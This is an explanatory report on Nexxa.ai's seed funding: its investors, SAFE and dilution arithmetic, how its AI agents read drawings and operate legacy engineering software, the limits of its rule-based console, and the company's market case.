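# Nexxa.ai's $9 million seed round and the case for AI agents in heavy industry

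## The funding round and the company

Nexxa.ai is a startup in Sunnyvale, California, that builds AI agents for engineers in heavy industry. On 21 January 2026 it announced a $9 million seed round led by Construct Capital, a venture capital firm that specialises in industrial startups. a16z speedrun, the startup accelerator run by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, also invested, as did earlier backers of Nexxa. In its release, *Rebuilding America and the World's Industrial Backbone With AI* (2026), Nexxa said it had raised $14 million in total. According to *Nexxa.ai* (Chowdhry, 2026), the new money will pay for more customer deployments, further product development and expansion into other kinds of heavy-industry work.

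Heavy industry usually means steel, chemicals and large machinery. Nexxa uses the term more widely, for work that designs, builds or runs large physical assets, and its article *Now is the moment to rebuild the industrial backbone with AI* (2026) names railways, electricity grids, factories, construction projects and ports. The German engineering group Siemens lists Nexxa as a partner, and its *Nexxa.ai* page includes oil and gas, metals and aerospace, but also pharmaceuticals and commercial buildings, which few people would call heavy industry. Lighting doesn't fit the usual meaning well either, but in September 2025 Nexxa reported work with more than 15 organisations in that industry, in *Nexxa.ai Launches Nexxa Nitro to Bring Applied AI* (2025). All these industries rely on engineers who draw up designs, estimates and proposals in specialised and often very old software.

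An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can open a program, take an action in it, check the result and choose the next step. For instance, an agent that helps with a construction bid might count the components on a drawing and then enter the quantities in the contractor's estimating software. Nexxa's agents work in the customer's existing software, so the customer does not need to replace it.

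Startups often spend more than they earn for years, and they cover the gap by selling parts of the company to investors in successive rounds. A pre-seed round typically pays for a first product and the first few customers. A seed round pays for a larger team and for evidence that more customers will buy. Once that evidence exists, the next round, Series A, pays for growth. These labels have no legal definition, and the sums vary widely. Across more than 1,000 recent rounds at software companies that keep their share registers with Carta, the median was $4.1 million for a seed round and $14.4 million for a Series A (Walker, 2026, *Carta Data LinkedIn*). Nexxa's $9 million round was more than twice that seed median. The market may explain part of the difference, since Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) shows that AI companies took more than 60% of the venture capital raised by startups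 on Carta's platform in the first quarter of 2026.

### From founding to seed round

*Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Bring Specialized AI to Heavy Industries* (2025) gives Nexxa's founding date as May 2024, while *Nexxa.ai*, a profile by the accelerator a16z speedrun, gives 2023. The two dates may mark different events, such as the first work on the idea and the company's legal formation. The later date is more specific and comes from Nexxa itself.

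The company has two founders. Philipp Wehn, the chief executive, spent several years at Siemens and its subsidiary Enlighted, which makes internet-connected devices, in jobs ranging from sales strategy to setting up new ventures, according to Wehn's interview with Pulse 2.0, *Nexxa.ai*. The accelerator's profile also lists work at the consulting firm Kearney and more than ten years in rail, metals, automotive and construction. David "DH" Huang, the chief technology officer, has more than 20 years in software, IT and manufacturing and a master's degree in cybersecurity from the University of California, Berkeley. Untapped Ventures, one of Nexxa's investors, also mentions Huang's time at the chipmaker TSMC and the data-security company IronKey in a post reproduced in *Nexxa.AI*, on the job site Simplify.

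Siemens is Wehn's former employer and one of only two customers that Nexxa named when it announced the seed round. The other is Matikon, an automotive supplier. Siemens also runs the Xcelerator Marketplace, an online catalogue that offers Nexxa's product. A large engineering group is a good reference for a company this young, but Siemens is a less independent one because the chief executive used to work there.

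Nexxa announced its first round, $4.4 million in pre-seed funding, on 21 July 2025. Besides the accelerator, the investors included Untapped Ventures, Augment Ventures, Beat Ventures, Propeller Ventures, SBI, Cross Atlantic Angels and Plug and Play. Individual investors included Pat McCarthy and Rick Berry. Nexxa planned to spend the money on engineering staff and on entering more industries. Untapped's post dates the round to 2024. Both dates could be right, because the kind of contract Nexxa used allows a company to take money from one investor at a time, over months.

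Two versions of the July release credit different backers. In one, a16z speedrun, Andreessen Horowitz's accelerator, "drove" the round. The PR Newswire copy of *Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Bring Specialized AI to Heavy Industries* credits Andreessen Horowitz itself. The difference matters if the investor's name is taken as a sign of quality, because a place in an accelerator is a much smaller commitment than a large investment from the firm's main funds. Nexxa had settled on the accelerator's name by January 2026, but the trade press did not always use it. SiliconANGLE's *Nexxa.ai raises $9M to streamline the world's industrial backbone with AI* (2026) names only "a16z".

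Nexxa joined the accelerator's fifth cohort. It ran from 28 July to 7 October 2025, according to Mobidictum's *a16z launches fifth Speedrun Accelerator with up to $1M in funding*, and ended with a Demo Day, where startups present to investors. On 30 September, a week before Demo Day, Nexxa launched Nitro, the platform that coordinates its agents, and said in the same release that it was preparing to raise a seed round. Nexxa announced the round less than four months later.

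### Who the investors are

Dayna Grayson, a former partner at the venture firm New Enterprise Associates, and Rachel Holt, a former Uber executive, formed Construct Capital in early 2020. Clark reported in The Information's *Uber, NEA Alums Launch $300 Million Fund to Back Supply Chain Startups* that they wanted to back the manufacturing, supply-chain and industrial startups that many venture capitalists overlook. The firm closed a $300 million third fund in March 2025. Chowdhry (2025), in *Construct Capital*, reported that the firm had $750 million in assets and typically invested $2 million to $10 million in companies between seed and Series A. Construct's earlier investments include Hadrian, which automates the production of precision machined parts, and Copia Automation, which makes tools for developers of industrial software.

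Nexxa fits that pattern closely in both sector and stage. Construct plans to spread the third fund over about two dozen companies, or roughly $12.5 million each before the firm's costs. The fund can therefore support a company again in later rounds, and each investment takes up a noticeable share of its money.

The Speedrun accelerator started in 2023 with games companies and now accepts startups from any sector, taking fewer than 1% of applicants, according to TechCrunch's *How to get into a16z's super-competitive Speedrun startup accelerator program*. Behrouzan and Lu (2025) describe its standard offer in *Drop EVERYTHING — speedrun SF applications are live* as $500,000 for 10% of the company, followed by another $500,000 in the company's next round if that round comes within 18 months. The accelerator takes no board seat but asks for the right to invest in later rounds. By April 2026 it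 had backed more than 250 companies, as Behrouzan and Lu (2026) reported in *Applications for a16z speedrun SR007 are now open*.

Whether Nexxa received the standard offer is not public. If it did, the first $500,000 was about a ninth of the pre-seed round, and the accelerator "drove" that round more by attracting other investors than with its own money. The second $500,000 would be about an eighteenth of the seed round. But Nexxa called the accelerator's part in the seed round "significant", which may point to a larger sum, and Behrouzan and Lu note that Andreessen Horowitz has put millions more into many companies from the programme.

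### SAFEs, priced equity and dilution

Nexxa raised its pre-seed money on a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", as Axios reported in July 2025. An investor pays now and receives a right to shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The startup accelerator Y Combinator introduced the contract in 2013, and Y Combinator's *The SAFE* describes it as a short document in which the valuation cap is usually the only term to negotiate. SAFEs made up 93% of pre-seed deals on Carta's platform in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *Understanding the SAFE (Simple Agreement for Future Equity)* (2026).

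Until it converts, a SAFE gives its holder no shares and no vote. Unlike a loan, it carries no interest and has no repayment date. If the company shuts down before the SAFE converts, the holder can claim the original sum, but only after the company's creditors are paid. The alternative is a priced equity round, in which investors and the company agree on a price per share, which sets a value for the whole company, and the investors receive their shares at once. They often get other rights too, such as board seats and vetoes over some decisions.

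The valuation cap sets the highest company value at which the SAFE can convert. In the current standard form the cap is "post-money", meaning that it counts the SAFE money as already inside the company. The investor's share is then a simple division:

*share bought = money paid ÷ post-money cap*

Nexxa's cap is not public, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that all $4.4 million came in at a post-money cap of $20 million. The SAFE holders have bought 4.4 ÷ 20, or 22%, and the founders and staff keep 78%. Now suppose that the company sells 20% of itself in a priced round for $9 million. Every earlier holding shrinks by a fifth, and the SAFE holders end up with 22% × 0.8, or 17.6%. This shrinkage is called dilution. With 10 million shares in existence just before the new money arrives, the sums look like this:

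| Invented example | Shares | Before the new round | After the new round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 7.8 million | 78% | 62.4% |
| SAFE holders ($4.4 million) | 2.2 million | 22% | 17.6% |
| New investors ($9 million) | 2.5 million | none | 20% |

The new investors pay $3.60 a share, which values the company at $45 million after the round. The SAFE holders paid the equivalent of $2.00. Their percentage has fallen, but the $4.4 million they invested is now worth $7.9 million at the new price. The cap rewarded them for investing early by fixing their price at a company value of $20 million, even though the company was worth more by the time they received shares.

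In real rounds, companies often set aside a new reserve of shares for future employees, and Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* explains that this dilutes SAFE holders too. In the example above, a 10% reserve would reduce their stake to 15.4%. Investors can also have different caps. If the accelerator had paid $500,000 for its standard 10% and the others had paid $3.9 million at the $20 million cap, the SAFE holders together would have bought 29.5% of the company, compared with 22% in the simple case.

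The 20% in the example is close to normal. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) reports that the median startup sold between 19% and 20% of its equity in a seed round, and that the median seed-stage company was worth $24 million after its round in the last quarter of 2025. At that valuation, Nexxa would have had to sell 37.5% of the company to raise $9 million. Founders rarely give up that much at this stage, so Nexxa's valuation was probably well above the median, though this is only an inference from the size of the round.

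### What is undisclosed, and the plan for a Series A

When Nexxa announced the seed round, it did not disclose its valuation, how much each investor put in, or what share of the company each now holds. The terms of the pre-seed SAFEs, including the cap, are also private, as is whether Construct has a board seat. Nexxa did not specify the form of the new investment, but Wehn told Axios in July 2025 that the next round would be priced equity. If the seed round was priced, the pre-seed SAFEs have converted into shares.

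Nexxa gives its total funding as $14 million, but the two announced rounds, $9 million and $4.4 million, add up to $13.4 million, which would normally round to $13 million. Nexxa described the $14 million as "including" the pre-seed round, so the remaining $600,000 or so could have come from an earlier source, perhaps the founders' first backers, but the company has not itemised it. Simplify lists two rounds totalling $13.4 million.

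On the day of the seed announcement, Axios reported that Nexxa was aiming for a Series A of $20 million to $30 million in the first quarter of 2027. Nexxa came fairly close to its previous target. In July 2025 Wehn wanted to raise up to $10 million in the fourth quarter of that year, and the company announced $9 million three weeks after the quarter ended. No further financing had become public by early December 2026, which is consistent with the plan to raise in 2027.

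The new target is more ambitious, at 1.4 to 2.1 times the median Series A that Walker (2026) reports, and the round would come little more than a year after the seed announcement. In *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows*, Walker followed 12,249 seed rounds and found that fewer than 30% of the companies that raised seed money in any quarter since the third quarter of 2021 had raised a Series A within two years. Nexxa's odds may be better than average, because its seed round was larger than most in that group and one of its investors, Construct, funds companies up to Series A.

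The median software company now sells 18% of itself in a Series A. If Nexxa sold that share for $20 million to $30 million, it would be valued at between $111 million and $167 million. In the invented example, selling 18% would cut the pre-seed investors' stake from 17.6% to 14.4% and leave the founders and staff with just over half of the company.

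## How the agents work inside existing engineering software

Nexxa is raising this money for a product it has described only in outline. An AI model first reads a customer's document or drawing. Nitro divides the work among Nexxa's agents and applies rules to what they do. The agents then work in the customer's own software, and an engineer checks the result.

The table separates what Nexxa has described from what is likely, given how other companies build such systems. The descriptions come from two releases, *Nexxa.ai Launches Nexxa Nitro to Bring Applied AI* and *Rebuilding America and the World's Industrial Backbone With AI*, and from an interview, TechIntelPro's *Philipp Wehn on Innovating Heavy Industry the AI Way* (2025).

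| Step | Described by Nexxa | Likely, but not described |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and drawings come in | Matikon adopted the technology to speed up its handling of customer enquiries | The system collects files from e-mail or a shared folder |
| A model reads them | The platform interprets technical drawings | Text recognition and an image model turn the page into a list of values |
| Nitro divides the work | Nitro coordinates several specialised agents | Each agent receives one part of the job and returns its result in a fixed format |
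| A console applies rules | The console keeps the work in line with operational standards | It checks values and permissions before an action goes ahead |
| Agents act in the customer's software | They use a programming interface or operate the screen | The system checks after each action whether it worked |
| An engineer checks the result | The engineer approves every output before it reaches production or customers | The engineer sees each value next to its source |

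### Reading drawings and dividing the work

A technical drawing combines text, symbols and geometry. The title block, a box in the corner, usually gives the part number, material and scale. Dimensions and tolerances (the deviations the designer will accept) appear beside the lines they describe. Optical character recognition (OCR) can turn a printed "120" into a number, but it cannot identify which edge is 120 millimetres long. To do that, the system needs a model that handles the image as well as the text.

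Nexxa probably uses both. It advertised for a *Senior Computer Vision AI/ML Engineer* to connect computer vision software to large language models and to vision-language models, which process images and text together. The duties in a November 2025 advertisement for a *Senior AI Engineer* include fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples from a narrower task, such as one industry's drawings.

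The boldest description comes from an investor, Untapped Ventures, which wrote in January 2026 that the agents can reason through complex schematics and work directly in AutoCAD, a widely used design program, "much like a human engineer would". The firm gave no example of a completed drawing.

Once the system has read a document, Nitro splits the job among several agents and passes results between them, which engineers call orchestration. According to Nexxa's February 2026 article, a single agent might, for example, analyse a network configuration, evaluate a project plan, or reconcile data held in several systems. A specialised agent needs only a short set of instructions and a few tools, so it is easier to test than one agent that does everything. The disadvantage is that one agent's mistake can cause errors in another's work. If the agent that reads the drawing passes on the wrong thickness,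 the agent that works out the cost will get the wrong result even if its arithmetic is correct.

The agents can use different models. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes an industrial alarm assistant that combines instructions, AI models and tools for reaching other systems. It uses a small model for simple coordination and a larger one for complex reasoning, because an operator is waiting and each step has to be fast. Nexxa may do something similar, but it has not published its design.

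Wehn told Pulse 2.0 that Nitro began as specialised deployments and later became a platform for managing many agents. The Siemens page about Nexxa still uses an older name, "Full Self Computing", for agents that observe, adapt and carry out workflows on their own. The seed announcement mentions only Nitro, and Nexxa has not explained how the two names relate. Full Self Computing may be the part that operates the computer and Nitro the part that coordinates the agents, or Nitro may be the newer brand.

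### Two routes into old software

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send commands and data to another. An agent could use an API to create an item in an estimating program, specifying its part number, quantity and material. The program would send back either the new item's number or an error message. The agent does not have to find a button, so it is unaffected if the software maker moves one.

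Many old programs have no API, especially those that a company wrote for itself decades ago. For these, Wehn told TechIntelPro, Nexxa trains computer vision models to operate the program's graphical interface. This is slower because the system must capture and interpret an image of the screen before it acts. But it can in principle work with any program that a person can operate, which matters in an industry full of software that nobody else supports.

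Nexxa's engineers probably mix several methods. In *Forward Deployed Engineer*, the company asked for experience automating desktop applications on Windows and Linux, and for familiarity with Selenium and Playwright. These tools control web browsers, usually by finding a button in the page's code instead of in a picture of the page. AutoCAD has programming interfaces and also accepts typed commands and scripts, so the agents in Untapped's example could be clicking through its menus or sending it commands.

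Nexxa has not published how often it connects through APIs and how often it operates programs through their screens. If most customers' programs have usable APIs, Nexxa's work resembles ordinary software integration with an AI model added. Otherwise, the company depends on operating screens, which is harder and less predictable.

### One action on the screen

Suppose an agent has to enter the steel grade S355 in a box labelled "Material". The agent first takes a screenshot. A detection model then finds the controls in the image and returns a rectangle for each one, with a score for how well it matches a known type. For this box, it might return a text field spanning 412 to 640 pixels across and 300 to 324 pixels down. OCR reads the word "Material" just to the left, and the agent links the label to the field because they are close together.

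The click goes to the middle of the rectangle, 526 pixels across and 312 down. If the system shrank the screenshot to half size before the model processed it, the system has to double both numbers first, or the click will land in the wrong place. The system then clicks with a simulated mouse, types "S355" with a simulated keyboard, and takes a second screenshot. The agent checks whether the box contains "S355" and whether anything else has changed. If a warning has appeared, or the program has replaced the entry with the nearest grade on its list, the agent has to deal with that before it moves to the next field.

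Nexxa has not published its own loop, but open software shows the general pattern. In HyperWrite's *The Self-Operating Computer Framework*, the model receives the screen, the objective and a record of its previous actions. It checks whether it has reached the objective and, if not, clicks, types or presses a key, then repeats the cycle. Nexxa's emphasis on training vision models suggests a more specialised system, with a detector that has learned the controls of one customer's program. Its job advertisement *Applied AI Engineer* lists experience with YOLO (a family of fast object detectors) and SAM (a model that outlines objects in an image) as an advantage.

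Robotic process automation (RPA) is the older way to automate such work. In its simplest form, a script replays recorded clicks and keystrokes. For example, it might click 526 pixels across and 312 down because the "Material" box was there during recording. When an update puts a "Coating" box at that position and moves "Material" 40 pixels lower, the script types the steel grade "S355" under "Coating". If that box accepts any text, no error appears, and the estimate goes ahead with S355 as its coating and no material.

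Better RPA tools use selectors, which identify a control by its internal name instead of its position. A selector still works after the control moves, but it can fail if an update changes the name. It also fails when the program runs on a remote server and the local computer receives only a picture of it. PHX Terminal's *AI Computer Vision* gives Citrix and VMware remote desktops as a typical example. The limitation is real, though PHX Terminal has an interest in pointing it out because it sells vision-based automation.

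An agent that looks for the label "Material" in a fresh screenshot can find the box in its new position. This is the substance of Fox's (2025) claim in *Meet Nexxa* that traditional automation tools "crumble" in fragmented, visual environments. Fox works for Propeller Ventures, one of Nexxa's investors. However, the agent may confuse two boxes with similar labels, and it may handle the same screen correctly one day and wrongly the next, while a script does the same thing every time. For a stable program and a task that never varies, a script is cheaper and easier to test.

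The distinction between RPA and AI agents has also become less clear. TechIntelPro's *Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Advance AI for Industrial Engineering* (2025) described Full Self Computing as "cognitive" RPA with usage-based pricing. Simplify still describes Nexxa's product as a no-code tool that monitors and repairs a company's existing automations, perhaps because its profile dates from an earlier stage of the company. RPA vendors have moved toward AI agents. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025* lists a June 2025 patent granted to UiPath, one of the largest RPA vendors, for AI agents that convert screen automation into API automation and back.

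### An illustration: a request for a quotation

Preparing a quotation is a good test of the design because it combines reading, calculation and data entry. It is also a problem for industrial suppliers. At the steel trader thyssenkrupp Materials Services, staff used to enter customer enquiries by hand in SAP, its business software, for a range of more than 200,000 products. An earlier tool automated part of the work but worked poorly when customers phrased their requests freely, the German trade magazine Stahl + Eisen reported. Matikon wanted Nexxa's technology for its own enquiries.

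In this invented example, a metalworking company receives an e-mail asking for 500 galvanised steel plates, which have a protective layer of zinc. A drawing is attached as a PDF. The company keeps its prices in a modern database with an API, but it prepares estimates in a 20-year-old program without one.

One agent reads the e-mail and the drawing and produces a list of values, each with a note of where it came from:

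| Item | Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 500 | E-mail | Clear |
| Material | S355 steel | Title block | Clear |
| Length and width | 200 × 120 mm | Front view | Clear |
| Thickness | 8 mm | Side view | Clear |
| Surface | Galvanised or painted | E-mail and drawing disagree | Needs a decision |

A second agent works out the cost. Each plate has a volume of 200 × 120 × 8 = 192,000 cubic millimetres. Steel weighs about 7.85 grams per cubic centimetre, so one plate weighs about 1.51 kilograms and all 500 weigh 754 kilograms. Through the API, the agent finds a steel price of $2 per kilogram, an hourly machine rate of $90 and a set-up charge of $150. It also finds that similar plates took three minutes each to cut. The sums are then:

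*steel: 754 kg × $2 = about $1,507*

*cutting: 500 × 3 minutes = 25 hours, × $90 = $2,250*

*total with set-up: $3,907*

With a 20% mark-up, the price comes to about $4,689 before the surface treatment. A well-built system does this arithmetic with ordinary code, because language models can make mistakes in calculations that such code gets right every time.

A third agent opens the old estimating program and fills in the fields through its user interface, checking each entry. It leaves the surface treatment blank and saves the estimate as a draft. The engineer receives the draft with the conflict marked and both passages side by side. The engineer calls the customer and chooses galvanising. The agent then adds the price, and the engineer approves and sends the quotation.

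A conflict between two documents is easy to detect, but a smudged number is not. The model can give each reading a confidence score, and the system can flag everything below a threshold. A low threshold lets wrong values through, while a high one makes the engineer check nearly everything and saves little time. The scores also have to be tested on the kind of drawing being read, because readings scored at 95% may not be correct 95% of the time.

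Other vendors have built agents for the same task. Synera's *Compact knowledge* (2025) describes quotation agents with direct access to a company's design, product-data and business systems. Nexxa's screen-based approach would matter most to customers who cannot give an agent such access.

### What the console's rules can guarantee

Nexxa emphasizes its rule-based console, which it says makes the agents' work compliant, explainable and auditable. It has not published a list of the console's functions. An engineer in a comparable job at the data-centre company Equinix builds queues of work for people to review, inboxes for decisions, and approval gates that an agent cannot pass without a person's consent, and such a console may have similar features.

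Rules work well for conditions that a program can check exactly. In the metalworking company, one rule might let agents draft a quotation but not send it. Another might block any estimate that lacks a material, quantity or thickness, and a third might require a manager's approval above $50,000. The console can also record every action with its time, the agent responsible and the document used, so the company can trace the source of a price if a customer disputes it.

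These guarantees hold only if the agent cannot bypass the console. Instructing the language model ("do not send quotations") is not enough, because the model may not follow the instruction correctly. It is safer to give the agent an estimating-program account that lacks permission to send anything.

Agents are harder to control when they work through the screen. When an agent sends a command through an API, the console can recognise "send quotation" and block it. On the screen, the same action is only a click at some position. To tell what the click will do, the console has to identify the button there, and it may rely on the same vision model that the agent used to select it. A limited user account partly solves this problem, but some old programs give every user the same rights.

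No rule can guarantee that the model read a dimension correctly. Suppose that in the quotation example it had read the 8 millimetres as 6, with high confidence. The entry would pass every rule because the thickness field is full, 6 millimetres is a common thickness for steel plate, and the agent has permission to enter it. The calculated steel cost would fall to $1,130 and the quoted price to about $4,236. If the customer accepted, the company would still have to spend $3,907 making 8-millimetre plates, and its profit would drop from $781 to about $329.

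Further checks can catch some of these errors. If the title block gives the weight of a plate as 1.5 kilograms, a rule can compare it with the calculated weight, which would be only 1.13 kilograms at the wrong thickness. If several dimensions along one edge should add up to the total length, a rule can check the sum. A second model can read the drawing independently, although both models may misread the same smudge. If the drawing gives the thickness only once and doesn't give the weight, the engineer is the last safeguard and has to check the completed form against the drawing.

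The claim that the work is "explainable" also needs care, because the reason a language model writes for its choice may not reflect how it actually arrived at the answer. A log can record exactly which value an agent entered and which document it used, so it is more useful to an auditor than the model's explanation.

Wehn told TechIntelPro that the AI does not design or make decisions autonomously and that engineers approve everything it produces. But Nexxa wrote in *Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Bring Specialized AI to Heavy Industries* that its agents act "autonomously or collaboratively", and Fox expects the "digital intern" to become a fully autonomous colleague. These statements are consistent if an agent takes many small steps alone and a person approves the final result. Nexxa has not specified when approval is required or whether customers may remove that requirement.

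### What Nexxa's engineers build for each customer

Nexxa's forward-deployed engineers work directly with one customer at a time, using the Nitro platform to build a system for that customer rather than delivering Nitro as a finished program to install. Wehn said in a16z speedrun's *Philipp Wehn*, "We think in solutions, not in products." Siemens accordingly lists Nexxa's offer as a service.

In *Applied AI Engineer*, Nexxa asks its engineers to start by learning how the customer's staff work and what data they have, and to decide with them what the system should do. The engineers then prepare the data, choose models, write prompts and connect the system to the customer's software. They test and deploy the system, and write runbooks that explain how to operate it and what to do when it fails. The job requires frequent travel to customers and at least five years of experience.

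For the metalworking company, the engineers would collect old drawings and finished quotations and find out how its estimators choose a mark-up. They would train the vision model to recognise the windows of the old estimating program, then run past enquiries through the system and compare its figures with the estimators'. Some of the most important rules may be known only to an experienced estimator, for example that a certain customer always wants tighter tolerances than the drawing shows.

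Nexxa builds these systems from what it calls a reusable toolbox, but it has not listed the contents. The toolbox probably includes the agent coordination, console, logs and basic screen loop, since every customer needs them. A connection to a commercial estimating program could serve every customer that uses the program. Pricing rules and test cases are specific to one customer, as is a vision model for software that no one else has. Reusing more of these components would reduce what Nexxa spends on each new customer.

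*Forward Deployed Engineer* mentions both cloud deployment and installation on the customer's own computers. A railway or defence supplier may not want its drawings to leave the building, but a local installation needs suitable hardware and can only use models that run on it.

Some of Nexxa's statements about speed are hard to reconcile with this amount of custom work. In its company profile on Built In, Nexxa describes its vision as a system that helps engineers "without any pre-training", but it currently trains vision models for individual programs. In the launch release for Nitro, it promised both delivery "within weeks" and a fully operational AI "from day one of implementation", which can both be true only if day one comes after the weeks of building and testing.

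The agents are also supposed to learn from the engineers they assist. Nexxa could retrain a model on engineers' corrections, have the system store corrected quotations and retrieve similar ones when a new enquiry arrives, or have its own staff rewrite the prompts and rules. Retrieval is quick to update and leaves the model unchanged, while retraining can improve one task and worsen another, so each new version needs fresh tests. Nexxa's *Senior AI Architect* advertisement includes retrieval from company data, evaluation and monitoring. Wehn has mentioned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Neither source establishes which method Nexxa uses at customers' sites today.

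### Unpublished details and the "patented" claim

Nexxa has not named the AI models behind its agents or said whether it trains its own, adapts open ones or pays another company for access. It has not published error rates for reading drawings or operating screens, or figures for how often engineers correct the agents' work. Independent tests can show how well such agents perform in general, but they cannot replace results from Nexxa's own system, because so much of it is specific to each customer.

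Nexxa called its Nitro platform "patented" when it launched it in September 2025, but gave no patent number. Web searches turn up no patent in Nexxa's name. The claim could still be true because a patent can be in an inventor's name, and US applications normally stay confidential for 18 months. Searching the patent registers by owner and inventor would settle the question.

There is some reason to doubt that Nexxa had a patent when it launched Nitro in September 2025, because the company was founded only 16 months earlier, in May 2024, and patents usually take longer. IP Author's *Systems and Methods for Applying Language Models as Super Agents* covers a US application in a related field, whose examiner takes an average of three years and three months to grant a patent. The applicant, Nexa AI, spells its name with one "x" and appears to be a different company. A paid fast track can make the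 wait much shorter, so a patent by September 2025 was possible. But Nexxa may also have used "patented" to mean that it had applied for a patent, and an application gives a company no right to stop competitors unless the patent office grants it. The seed announcement four months later does not use the word "patented".

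## The case made by the founders and investors

Nexxa's founders and investors base their case mainly on the market. They believe that ordinary software has served heavy industry badly for decades, and that AI agents now allow a small specialist to serve it well.

The case starts with the time engineers lose to manual work. Before founding Nexxa, Wehn managed 18 engineers who still worked manually while AI was taking over tasks in marketing and sales, according to Wehn's profile on the a16z speedrun site. Wehn told TechIntelPro that talented colleagues in industry lost "countless hours" to repetitive tasks because their software was old and fragmented. A railway planning its maintenance, for example, may have to combine data from a business system, an engineering program, Excel files and paper forms. If the programs can't exchange data, an engineer has to copy it between them and check it.

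The railway could replace everything with one modern system, but that is risky. Nexxa warned in its February 2026 article that a single broken connection between programs can stop a factory and cost millions. Standard software doesn't solve the problem either, because much of the work depends on rules and exceptions specific to one plant or network. Nexxa argues that AI models, unlike older scripted automation, can now read unstructured documents and handle exceptions reliably enough for engineering work. Agents added to the existing programs would then give a customer much of the benefit of new software without the danger of switching. They could also capture some of what experienced engineers know before those engineers retire.

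The case starts from lost hours that are hard to verify, because Wehn describes them from experience and Nexxa has not published a measurement. Nexxa also has to explain why industry would adopt AI agents faster than it adopted connected sensors and smart factories. Those technologies, promoted as "Industry 4.0", were supposed to transform the same companies, but Nexxa concedes that adoption was slow. It argues that AI models have since improved, that rising costs have put companies under more pressure, and that early customers have already seen results. Cost pressure could also hurt Nexxa's sales, because a company short of money may postpone buying new software.

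Nexxa expects the old programs to disappear eventually. It plans to start by connecting customers' tools and automating important tasks, then rewrite or replace old components over five to seven years. This makes the opportunity larger for investors, because a supplier can charge more for a core system than for an addition to one. But customers would then face the risk of replacing old software, which they had turned to Nexxa to avoid. Replacing one program at a time, while agents keep the rest connected, might reduce that risk.

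### Mid-sized companies

Wehn's most distinctive argument is about mid-sized companies. Suppliers of large custom systems have traditionally sold to governments and the biggest corporations, in deals worth $10 million or more. A mid-sized rail supplier or builder can't afford that, and its work is too specialised for a standard product, so it gets by with Excel and e-mail. In *The 90% Problem*, a slide deck that summarises Nexxa's pitch, dyb (2026) names the data-analysis company Palantir as a supplier that could serve only the largest customers, and puts Nexxa's own contracts in the six figures. The 90% in the title is the share of industrial software problems that dyb considers specialised, and is probably a rough impression.

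An invented example shows how much the price matters. Suppose a manufacturer could save $1 million a year by automating its quotations. A custom system costing $20 million would take 20 years to pay for itself, even with no running costs. A contract for $300,000 a year would leave the manufacturer $700,000 better off each year.

The supplier also has to cover its costs at that price. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, a custom system that takes 40 engineer-years to build costs the supplier $10 million. A price of $300,000 would pay for little more than one engineer-year. The mid-market argument therefore depends on greatly reducing the work each customer requires. Nexxa expects its reusable toolbox to provide much of that reduction, and dyb adds that AI coding tools have made custom software far cheaper to write.

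According to dyb, Nexxa's real protection against rivals is trust, because industrial buyers prefer suppliers who understand their work and their tolerance for risk. Low costs alone won't protect Nexxa, since rivals can use the same coding tools. Wehn's years in rail and at Siemens should help the company earn buyers' trust. Nexxa also tries to sell to managers who are responsible for a unit's profit and care more about margins than about AI.

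Wehn told TechIntelPro that many large competitors demand big contracts up front, while Nexxa starts small and expands once its system has proved useful. This shifts some of the risk from the customer to Nexxa, whose engineers have to do much of the custom work before the customer decides whether to buy more.

Nexxa's customers only partly fit Wehn's argument. In *Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Bring Specialized AI to Heavy Industries*, the company said its early customers included both Fortune 100 companies and mid-sized firms. Of the two customers it has named, Siemens is far too large to be the kind of company Wehn has in mind, while Matikon seems closer.

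### What persuaded the investors

When Nexxa announced its first round in July 2025, its backers mostly praised the founders and the market. Fox, of Propeller Ventures, called Wehn and Huang relentless and complementary, and described industrial engineering as stubbornly manual, with an overstretched workforce. Fox also hoped that faster engineering would release billions of dollars in stalled projects, including climate projects. Sonali Vijayavargiya, managing partner of Augment Ventures, emphasised Wehn's understanding of problems that existing products fail to solve. Troy Kirwin, a partner at a16z speedrun, praised Nexxa's focus on execution and called its potential "enormous".

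By January 2026 the emphasis had moved to results. In *Rebuilding America and the World's Industrial Backbone With AI*, Camila Key Saruhashi of Construct Capital argued that even traditional industries move fast when AI fits into their existing work and brings a measurable return within weeks. Andrew Chen, a general partner at a16z speedrun, was impressed by how quickly Nexxa had produced "hard business outcomes" for its customers. Vijayavargiya pointed to returns in industries where complexity had slowed adoption, and thought Nexxa could build a "category-defining company". Untapped Ventures said it invested again because of customer demand, fast deployment and evidence that the platform made customers more productive.

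None of these statements includes a figure for what a customer saved. All five investors' holdings would also gain value if Nexxa raised its next round at a higher price, and public praise may help it do so. Investors who turned Nexxa down do not appear in its announcements.

Even so, investors can often see contracts and customer data that outsiders cannot. Untapped's decision to invest again is better evidence than its praise, although existing investors sometimes invest more mainly to keep their ownership share from shrinking.

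Other venture capitalists have made similar investments. Arrakis, a seven-month-old company based in London and Paris, is developing AI agents for aerospace, energy, logistics and manufacturing. It had raised about $38 million by July 2026 and was valued at $140 million, according to Fortune's *Arrakis, a startup betting AI's biggest payoff is in industrial sectors* (2026). This funding supports the view of Nexxa's investors that the market is attractive, but it weakens Wehn's description of it as "neglected".

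### The $3.7 trillion infrastructure gap

Nexxa's February 2026 article presents ageing infrastructure as a source of demand and cites a US investment gap of $3.7 trillion over ten years. The figure comes from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), a professional association whose members would benefit from more construction. ASCE (2025) estimated that US infrastructure needs $9.1 trillion between 2024 and 2033 to reach a good state of repair, and that public and private investment will cover about $5.4 trillion.

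But the gap is a shortage of money, and Nexxa's agents do engineering work. A new bridge doesn't need an estimate if nobody will pay to build it. Rail, which Nexxa usually names first among its industries, also accounts for only $32 billion of the gap, or less than 1%. Wastewater and stormwater systems account for $690 billion, roads for $684 billion, and schools for $429 billion.

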